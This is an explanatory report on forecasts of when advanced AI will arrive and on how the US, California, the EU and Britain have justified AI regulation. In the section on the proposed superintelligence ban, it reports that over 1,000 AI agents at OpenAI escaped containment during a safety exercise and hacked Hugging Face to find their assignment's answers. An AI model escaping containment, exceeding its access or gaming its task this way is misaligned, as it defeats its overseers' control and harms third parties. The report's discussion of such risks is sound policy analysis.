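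The wording of the question matters even more. In the same survey, the median forecast for when machines would be able to do every occupation, which the survey called full automation of labour, was 2116. That is 69 years after the median date for machines beating humans at every task. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that beat humans at every task should also beat them in every occupation. The gap is a framing effect, in which people answer nearly the same question differently depending on its wording.

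Sarma and colleagues explain part of the gap between forecasts for automating every task and every occupation by treating full automation as also requiring companies to adopt the machines. But according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest round, the question was about when every occupation *could* be automated, and the survey's authors don't know why the gap is so large. Perhaps "every task" makes people think about AI's general abilities, while "every occupation" makes them think of the one job that would hold out longest. Sarma and colleagues also note that changes in wording can move the answer by 10 to 15 years even when the definition stays the same.

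AI Impacts ran the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026.

| Survey | Median for every task | Years away at the time | Median for every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 | – |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 |

If the forecast of 2016 had held steady, the event would have been 37 years away in 2024. Researchers put it at 18.

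AI Impacts invited only people who had published in 2023 at six leading AI venues. About 10% replied, and 1,580 responses were usable. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at such venues. These researchers see unreleased systems, although they may have financial reasons to expect fast progress. The answers were more than 18 months old when published, so they predate nearly all the results described below.

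### Panels and platforms

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people every month with new questions. It includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events). In the eighth round, in April and May 2026, panelists answered questions about AGI, using a stricter definition than most. The system must be on sale, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much as the human.

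The median expert gave an 80% chance that such a system will exist before 2100, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). If it does, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

The panel's 2050 figure for AGI leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. Multiplying each probability by 0.8 to include it gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with the chance reaching 50% in about 2057. These figures are approximate because they combine the median answers to two separate questions. The implied hazard rate is about 1.7% a year until 2039 and 2.6% a year for the decade after that. The second rate is close to the 2.8% in the opening example of a hazard whose median arrival is 25 years away.

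The panel also forecast AGI indirectly, by predicting whether more than half of its own members will agree that AGI exists. This makes the question easier to settle, but a panellist who expects colleagues to be slow to admit that AGI exists should give a later date than for AGI itself. In the comments on *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, a forum post, readers complained that the institute had presented answers to another question of this type as plain probabilities, and the institute corrected its report.

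On forecasting platforms, anyone can enter a probability and revise it at any time. The best known is Metaculus, where each question has written criteria for deciding the outcome. Over five years, the average forecast there fell from about 50 years until AGI to about 5, according to Forethought. Platform forecasts change in response to news much faster than survey results do. Their usual strength is that people can check their calibration, meaning whether events given a 20% chance happen about one time in five. Nobody can do this for AGI yet, because no AGI forecast has come true or expired in a way that would allow a fair score.

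### Extending a trend

Model builders start from measurements, the most influential of which comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI system succeeds at a given rate, usually 50% or 80%. It calls this length the time horizon. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the time horizon's doubling time at about 210 days over the longer run, but 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025.

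In May 2026 METR measured an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Suppose that AI can replace a software engineer once it can do tasks that take a person a working month, or about 167 hours. That is 54 times longer, or 5.75 doublings. If the 80% horizon doubles every 135 days, AI would reach that threshold in June 2028; if it doubles every 210 days, AI would reach it in August 2029. If the threshold is a working year instead, the dates become October 2029 and September 2031.

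The measurements are precise, but the forecast depends on a threshold that forecasters have to choose. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group that includes Daniel Kokotajlo, built its model on the trend in time horizons and now accepts this criticism. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to full automation of coding, or whether any finite one does. People also disagree strongly about whether the doublings will keep speeding up. The group now prefers to extend the trend in how much AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies, which is closer to what it wants to know but much harder to measure.

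### The AI Futures Project changes its mind

The group became famous in 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly become far more capable than people. The scenario illustrates how an early arrival might go. Kokotajlo's own median forecast was already later than 2027 when the group was writing the scenario, but many readers took the title as a prediction.

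In December 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new model, which put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its old model did. *AI Futures Model* (2025) says a main reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. A Japanese trade article, *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026), gives the representative dates as May 2031 for the full automation of coding and July 2034 for superintelligence.

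The forecasts then started moving back toward earlier dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported that by April 2026 Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is AI so useful that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using it for coding. In August the project's timelines shortened slightly again, and Kokotajlo, the member with the shortest timelines, gave a 50% chance of a "superhuman AI researcher" before 2029. At that point a company would rather fire all its human researchers than lose its AI ones.

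The largest revision came on 10 November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. Their estimates of the chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 range from 35% to 65%. The biggest reason for the revision was a study that METR had published five days earlier.

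### METR's study of Anthropic

To find out whether AI is already speeding up AI development, METR researchers worked at Anthropic for more than eleven weeks from mid-August, with far more access than outsiders normally get. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and headcount, and internal surveys, and they held about 15 interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, although Anthropic provided free use of its models.

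The main measurement uses an index that combines many benchmark scores into one number for each model. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train the models was not the cause. Its researchers guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. They found no serious bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next twelve months, but they had changed their minds about the bottlenecks several times as they learned more.

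The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers only statistical noise. Under other reasonable analysis choices, METR's estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and it was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR saw two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Overall, METR judged the new rate to be "around twice" the old one on well-specified tasks, but 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it.

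Readers can't check much of this. Under the agreement, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR could say that it had done so. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. The original ran to about 100 pages, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that he acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

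McCandlish's reason is fair, and if METR is right, it is also a safety reason. But readers still have to trust METR for the most influential evidence of the year. METR also depends on the company's goodwill for access, as critics pointed out in Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). Even so, METR has been willing to disagree with the company. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

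### From a faster year to a date

Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's findings imply a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI alone. Adding 80% of the extra 0.9 to 1 gives about the same figure. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given a probability of under 4% that the effect would be so large by November. They then used several methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

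| Method | Superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgment in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in speed-up per point on the capability index | July to December 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their own model that match the 1.7-fold figure | median of February 2027 |

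The last date gets later if the model also has to match a much smaller AI effect in May.

The agreement between these methods is less impressive than it looks because most of them use data from the same company over the same year. If that year was unusual, the forecasts will all be too early. If the true acceleration was 1.4-fold and AI caused 80% of it, the AI effect would be about 1.3-fold instead of 1.7-fold. The researchers wrote that they had published in a hurry and might have made modelling errors, though they thought these were very unlikely to change the main conclusions.

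Zvi Mowshowitz, who takes the danger from AI very seriously, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than as a real possibility.

### Reasons to update less

The economist-style objections come mostly from Karthik Tadepalli, who had at first largely confirmed METR's findings. Two and a half weeks after the report, *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) argued that people, including Tadepalli, had revised their views too far.

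The METR report measured how fast Anthropic improves its models. It provides no evidence on whether AI that is superhuman at AI research would soon be superhuman at everything else. People with long timelines usually doubt that it would. They expect progress to slow where AI needs data that only the outside world can supply, or where nobody can easily score the results. The report gives people who held that view in October no reason to drop it.

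Tadepalli also thinks that METR credited AI with too much of the speed-up. Researchers use computing power for experiments as well as for training, and METR ruled out only training compute as the cause. If Anthropic's experimental compute grew at twice its usual rate, that alone would produce a 1.24-fold acceleration, according to a model by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. A company whose researchers had become more productive would have good reason to buy more computing power for their experiments.

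In informal polls, Anthropic employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double the figure of a few months earlier, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Employees could be 12 times as productive while the pace of progress only doubles, because experiments would still take as long to run. Even a fourfold speed-up is a strong claim, though. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, it would mean that the company would be just as well off if it had no AI and every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour, including in meetings.

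Tadepalli had earlier used a sevenfold speed-up to explain METR's result. The same model implies, implausibly, that a company with that speed-up would rather fire 98% of its researchers, or lose 91% of its experimental compute, than give up AI. OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its compute to keep AI. Tadepalli calculates that this answer implies a speed-up of only about 1.3-fold in people's work and 1.10 to 1.12-fold in overall progress.

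OpenAI asked its researchers how much they would give up to use the newest models rather than GPT-5.2, an older model that was already useful. Their answers therefore exclude the value of GPT-5.2 itself, and they come from OpenAI rather than Anthropic. Tadepalli expects the true figure to be only a little higher. Multiplying the two effects, 1.24 and about 1.11, gives an acceleration of roughly 1.4. This is well below METR's central estimate of 1.9, so either something else sped up Anthropic's progress or one of these figures is too low. The result happens to match the 1.4 that METR got by including every developer's models.

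Google DeepMind's progress is further evidence that AI help is not yet decisive in AI development. If it were, a company with weaker internal models should keep falling behind, yet DeepMind's latest models have largely closed the gap with OpenAI's and Anthropic's public models. Tadepalli grants that DeepMind may still be behind on unreleased models.

Another objection is that benchmarks overstate AI's abilities. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR's time-horizon trend with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their staff's use of AI. On real research work, AI systems achieved 80% success only on tasks of around 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the AI's favour, and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark trend predicts tasks 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of this gap arises because METR timed people who were new to a task, while an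 expert in the area might be up to ten times faster.

A 33-fold gap takes only about five doublings to close, or less than two years at 135 days each. Naam's more damaging finding for the forecasts is that OpenAI's real-world figure grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts. If that continues, the gap will widen and forecasts based on benchmarks will be badly wrong. But five months is a short period for judging a growth rate, and the evidence supporting the forecasts has the same weakness.

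### How earlier forecasts turned out

Nobody can score a forecast of AGI yet, but many of the people who make them have also forecast smaller milestones. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, checked a number of these smaller forecasts against the previous 18 months. He found that superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and always expected too little progress. AI experts did better but also expected too little. The heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, as the progress they predicted within six months tended to take six to 18.

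| Milestone | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Longest software task at 80% success | LEAP experts: 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours by May 2026 |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

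Todd's own forecasts were above average for the panel on both tests. The LEAP experts' time-horizon forecast was nearly overtaken while the survey was still open.

Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, the median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem, comparable to the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd lists an AI solution to one of the Millennium problems in September 2026, less than two years after the survey. In November, Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous of these problems. Todd had given only a 7% chance of such a result by the end of 2027. Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, according to thezvi's *AI #196*.

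Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof, so an AI system can practise on millions of problems with reliable marks. Most jobs have nothing like that, so the forecasting error in mathematics does not mean that AGI will also come 28 years early. The same forecasters were about right that AI would have little effect on GDP and employment by now. The record suggests that experts have greatly underestimated the pace of progress on tasks that a machine can score, but have so far been roughly right about the economy as a whole.

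Progress could also be slower. The panel behind Stanford's AI100 study, which reviews the field every five years, warns that the method behind recent advances, using ever more data and computing power, is running into limits on both. Smith (2026) reports in *AI100 Longitudinal Study Examines How AI Has Entered the Mainstream* that the same panel remarks that few people five years ago predicted where AI would be today.

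### The case for broad timelines

Toby Ord thinks almost everyone should spread their probability over a very wide range of dates, and that the usual argument over whether timelines are short or long is a mistake. One reason is that well-informed people have disagreed for years, so anyone confident of a narrow range has to believe that their equally well-informed opponents are very unlikely to be right. The other is that forecasters are much less certain than their reputations suggest.

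Kokotajlo is the best example. Before the November revision, Ord divided Kokotajlo's forecast for AI as good as top human experts by US presidential term:

| Presidential term | Chance that such AI arrives |
|---|---|
| The current one, to January 2029 | 28% |
| The next | 35% |
| The one after that | 13% |
| Later, or never | 24% |

Even a forecaster known for short timelines thought the current president would probably leave office first, and gave almost a one in four chance that the next two presidents would too. Ord's own forecast is for AI that doubles the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if its aims were wrong. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years.

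A simple way to build a broad forecast is to average other people's forecasts, weighted by how much one trusts each. Suppose someone gives the AI Futures Project a 20% chance of being right and the LEAP panel 80%. Both forecast when AI will be able to do nearly all office work, though their definitions aren't identical. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of this happening before 2028 (within 13 months) at about 50%, and the LEAP panel puts it at about 3%. The weighted average is 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 3%, or about 12%, even though this person mostly trusts the slower forecast. The same weights leave at least a 48% chance that such AI hasn't arrived by 2050.

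Disagreement alone doesn't make both sides equally credible, which is a weakness in Ord's advice. A group that has repeatedly predicted slower progress than occurred should get less weight, and given Todd's results, this applies at least to the superforecasters. The age of the forecasts also matters. The LEAP answers predate the summer's mathematics results and METR's study, and the researcher survey is older still. But in April, with the same public evidence, the AI Futures Project already expected AI decades sooner than LEAP did, so newer data would probably close only part of the gap. Sarma and colleagues likewise found that people in the same organisation, with similar training and the same data, reach very different conclusions.

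### Medians that move by decades

Forecasts from researchers, prediction platforms and models have all moved towards earlier dates over the past five years. Sarma and colleagues think the agreement between separate methods strengthens the evidence. It does somewhat, but the methods aren't really separate, because forecasters on platforms read the surveys, panellists look at METR's charts, and everyone reacted to ChatGPT.

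That consistency also suggests that forecasters reacted too little to new information each time. If they made full use of their evidence, new information would move their medians later about as often as earlier, since anyone who expects to move a forecast earlier next year should do so now. The next change could still be towards a later date. The AI Futures Project moved its model three to five years later in December 2025, for what seemed like good reasons, and had undone the change within a year.

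The size of the changes in these forecasts matters more to a government than any of the current dates. The median date for full automation of labour moved 48 years, from 2164 to 2116, between two surveys a year apart, and later moved to 2098. Nothing that happened between the first two surveys could justify so large a change. An official who had planned around 2164 would have had to start again twice. Forecasters may well move the dates they favour in December 2026 by more than a decade before a law that parliament starts drafting now comes into force.

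## How governments have justified acting or waiting on AI

Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive change so much that they are a poor basis for law, and governments have mostly avoided relying on them. The clearest exception is a 2016 American argument for doing little, which rested partly on the claim that general AI was decades away.

### Decades away, as of 2016

The National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across US federal agencies, concluded in *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) that long-term concerns about super-intelligent AI "should have little impact on current policy".

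It gave several reasons to expect a long wait for general AI. AI had made remarkable progress on narrow tasks such as image recognition, but decades of attempts to broaden narrow systems into general ones had achieved little. Experts in private companies agreed that general AI was at least decades off. Forecasters had also been too optimistic before. In 1957 the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that computers would beat people at chess within ten years, but this took forty years.

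The report's cover letter more specifically called broad human-level AI "very unlikely" within 20 years, or by 2036. The council's own evidence doesn't support that much confidence. It cited a survey in which half the researchers gave human-level AI at least an even chance by 2040. With a constant hazard rate, that implies a 44% chance by 2036. If the rate starts at zero and rises steadily, the chance is still 38%. The council fairly called the survey highly uncertain, but it also noted that technology forecasts looking more than ten years ahead had rarely been more accurate than a coin flip, which also applies to its own 20-year forecast.

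The council's better argument, which did not depend on a date, was that the right policies for the near and medium term were "almost exactly the same" whether or not the fears were justified. It held that the best way to prepare for extreme risks was to deal with the security, privacy and safety problems that AI already posed, and to fund research on the longer-term ones. Favouring such robust measures was reasonable in 2016, when no company had a system worth stopping. But work on privacy and self-driving cars doesn't produce a treaty with China or a legal power to halt the training of a model. Such preparations take years and are useful mainly if advanced AI arrives.

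The computer scientist Stuart Russell had already answered this kind of argument in a 2014 newspaper article with Stephen Hawking and two other physicists. They wrote that if a superior alien civilisation sent a message saying it would arrive in a few decades, people would not just tell it to call when it got here. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell gave the example of an asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. He argued that nobody would say it was too soon to worry, because when to start depends on how long the solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives.

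Russell's examples assume a known arrival, which nobody had for AI. Uncertainty weakens the case for expensive preparation, since the event may never happen. But the time remaining could also be shorter than the time needed to prepare, so uncertainty does not justify ignoring lead times.

The council did allow for being wrong, by recommending that a subcommittee watch for milestones on the way to general AI and report them to senior officials. Researchers had suggested several, including a single method that could do the work of many, and "transfer learning", in which a model trained to translate English into Spanish could quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write Russian poetry. Large language models did both within a few years. But the council had not decided what the government should do when AI reached a milestone, apart from telling senior officials, so the milestones were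 not triggers like those used on the Thames. The council also warned that competition could make companies more secretive and progress harder to monitor, and METR's heavily redacted study of Anthropic suggests it was right.

### California's veto

By 2024 the argument had shifted from dates to evidence. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to "create, publish and abide by" safety protocols, as Zvi Mowshowitz put it in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*. They would also have needed yearly outside audits. The state attorney general could have held them liable if their models caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety, according to the broadcaster KQED.

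Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used for anything risky. He agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but he rejected a law "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI's capabilities.

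Newsom mentioned no date, but an analysis of AI's trajectory is a kind of forecast, since analysts measure how capabilities have grown and extend the trend. He was therefore asking for a better, or at least better-documented, forecast, not proof that somebody had already been hurt. Some members of Congress came closer to demanding proof. In a letter quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell's *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Zoe Lofgren and others objected that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. The bill's author, Scott Wiener, argued from existing threats rather than a forecast. He told KQED that people were already trying to shut down electric grids and build chemical weapons, and that large models could make it easier.

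Casper and colleagues argue that requiring strong evidence before regulating AI can block the rules that would produce that evidence, since companies have little reason to publish embarrassing findings.

### Laws that make companies disclose

After the veto, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice. In their June 2025 report, they were unsure whether the gravest warnings about AI were correct, but concluded that inaction would have extremely serious consequences if they were. They also noted that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would do enormous harm without seeing one explode. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53. New York and Illinois followed with similar laws.

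| Law | Main requirements | Start |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Follow a published safety plan; yearly audits; liability for harm | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits | January 2027; audits from 2028 |

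The New York and Illinois details are from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

California's legislature gave reasons for SB 53 in the law's text, and none depends on when AGI will arrive. It cited concern that advanced AI could develop capabilities that create risks of hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, and a need to alert policymakers to risks from the most advanced systems. It added that less advanced models might also become dangerous one day and require another law. Each year a state department must advise whether the law's definitions still fit the technology.

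Newsom signed SB 53 even though it uses the kind of threshold he had criticised a year earlier, applying to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. He probably cared more about the burden on companies, which was the main difference from the earlier bill. SB 53 requires no audits, adds no new liability for catastrophes, and lets companies largely write their own safety rules.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supported all three state laws but called them transparency legislation. By June 2026 he wanted binding rules that were based on those for aviation and would require models to pass technical tests. He too justified going further by pointing to the present, saying "now the risks are clearly here".

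A year earlier, though, Amodei had used a predicted timeline to argue against a proposal by Republicans in Congress to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. Quartz's *Anthropic's CEO has a problem with the GOP's push* quotes him as saying that AI could fundamentally change the world within two years, and that "in 10 years, all bets are off." The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed ban in July 2025, but many senators had other objections, such as the loss of state laws protecting children and musicians.

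Amodei's conclusion doesn't depend on his two-year forecast. Under the LEAP expert panel's much slower forecast, the chance that AGI arrives by 2035 is still about one in seven. A government that bars itself from acting for a decade needs to be confident that nothing important will happen in that time, and even forecasters who expect slower progress aren't that confident.

### Europe and Britain

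The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". They must test the models (including by simulated attack), reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025.

The EU's AI Act classes a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's law. Because the definition is relative, legislators didn't need to predict how capable models would be in any given year. The European Commission can also change the computing threshold. The Act's preamble lists models that copy themselves or escape human control among the possible risks, but gives no date for them.

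Britain chose to study AI before legislating. In October 2023 Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said the government would not rush to regulate, because it couldn't write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. A week later the government set up what is now the AI Security Institute, whose original mission was to "minimise surprise" from rapid and unexpected advances. Officials also prepared five scenarios for AI in 2030, from a dangerous breakthrough to a disappointment, without choosing one as the forecast.

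Funding an institute that tests models is reasonable for a government that doesn't know when AI risks will arrive. Like the asteroid search, the institute provides information. Unlike astronomers, however, it depends on companies to let it test their models, because no law obliges them to.

The British government's National Risk Register shows how a planning horizon can make a hazard less visible. It scores acute risks, such as pandemics and floods, by their likelihood over the next five years, or two years for deliberate attacks. In 2023 the government listed AI among "chronic" risks, which erode security or the economy over a longer period and don't get a likelihood score. In 2025 it moved the chronic risks to a separate analysis.

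A five-year window is long enough to score an AI catastrophe. Suppose AGI has a 13% chance of arriving within five years, the same as the hazard in the opening example, and one arrival in ten leads to a catastrophe (an invented figure). The chance of a catastrophe within five years would be 1.3%, which is in the middle one of the register's five likelihood bands. The better reason for leaving AI unscored is that nobody has data to support the one-in-ten figure. But without a score, ministers cannot easily compare AI with the pandemics and floods that compete for the same money.

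Britain's position has since become more urgent. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has called for a global pact based on the principle that humans must always control AI, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026).

### The American order of June 2026

President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI on his first day back in office, and his administration resisted most new rules. Mondaq (2026), which publishes legal commentary, attributes a later change in the administration's approach to the arrival of more capable models. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order on AI and cybersecurity. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026), it was the first of his AI orders to give the federal government a role in assessing what advanced systems can do.

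The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the following process.

1. Agencies develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks.
2. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.
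4. The government and the developer choose partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, who get the model early so that they can strengthen their defences.

The order uses a measured ability as its trigger and contains no forecast of AGI. It also rules out mandatory licences. Some officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI", referring to the agency that approves medicines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*.

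The 30 days look more like a political compromise than an estimate of how long defenders need. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a draft in May had allowed up to 90 days and that some in the industry had pushed for 14. The framework may be less voluntary than it appears. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until July. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes the result as licensing in practice.

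### A proposal to ban superintelligence

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter policy. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause all advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules in place. Individuals who broke the ban could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty".

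The sponsors also cited recent events. That summer, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, also quotes past promises by OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic to stop or pause development if they could not keep it safe. Casar said that in four years AI had gone from the first version of ChatGPT to models nobody could properly control. His argument is based on the speed of progress, so it would apply whether superintelligence was two years away or twenty.

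The bill's weakness is that its definition is too broad. It would ban any system that can match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Current models arguably qualify. This would turn a precaution against a future system into a ban on products that companies sell today, and give those companies a strong reason to fight it. In November Casar gave priority to a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

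### Amodei's waiting period

AI companies have been more willing than legislators to talk about dates. In an essay on 12 September, Anthropic co-founder Amodei warned that within six to 12 months, AI agents with the wrong aims might be able to do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. But the legislation he outlined in a second essay on 30 November did not depend on either timeframe.

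According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei wants developers of the most advanced models to assess risks whenever they start training a model or using it internally, and to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Under his proposal, regulators could block training or release. He prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power, but would let a qualified agency decide where to set the thresholds.

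The newest idea is to make a company that creates a much more capable model wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop the next one. The company could still use the model for safety work during that time, and an agency could extend the wait. The purpose is to give people time to study each model first.

The effect of a fixed wait depends on how fast AI is developing. Suppose a company produces a new generation every six months, and a 90-day wait delays each one by the full 90 days. A generation would then take nine months, or 50% longer. If AI had cut the time per generation to one month, the same wait would raise it to four months, or four times as long. The real delay would be smaller, because the company could keep working with its older models. Still, a fixed wait would slow development relatively little if AI improves slowly and a great deal if AI starts to improve itself quickly,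 so legislators don't need to agree on a forecast to support it.

Competition is a bigger difficulty. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). If each wait delayed American companies by its full length and Chinese companies didn't wait, the lead would be gone after two to six generations. Amodei proposes combining the rules with tighter export controls on chips, which might preserve the lead but would make an agreement with China harder to reach.

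Others think the plan is too weak. Amodei calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports Casar's reply that Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

### Sacks's case against new rules

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, opposes this kind of regulation without claiming that advanced AI is far away. In a September post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI to go ahead and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them. He wrote that they were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. He also argued that they already had a strong incentive to be careful, because they would be liable if their products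 enabled a damaging cyberattack.

After Amodei's second essay, Sacks accused him of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect the companies they are supposed to restrain. VandeHei and Allen quote him as saying that large companies can absorb the fixed cost of audits and evaluators, but small ones can't. Amodei's plan would exempt smaller companies, but the objection still has some force. A start-up would face the costs only as it approached the frontier, which is when its models would become dangerous, but also when it would begin to compete with Anthropic.

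Sacks's advice to slow down voluntarily is harder to follow than it sounds. Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, but Google released four new models between mid-October and mid-November. If only the most worried companies slow down, the others catch up and AI capabilities keep advancing. The companies could agree to slow down together, but Sacks also told them not to seek an exemption from antitrust law to form a cartel. Amodei says some kinds of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

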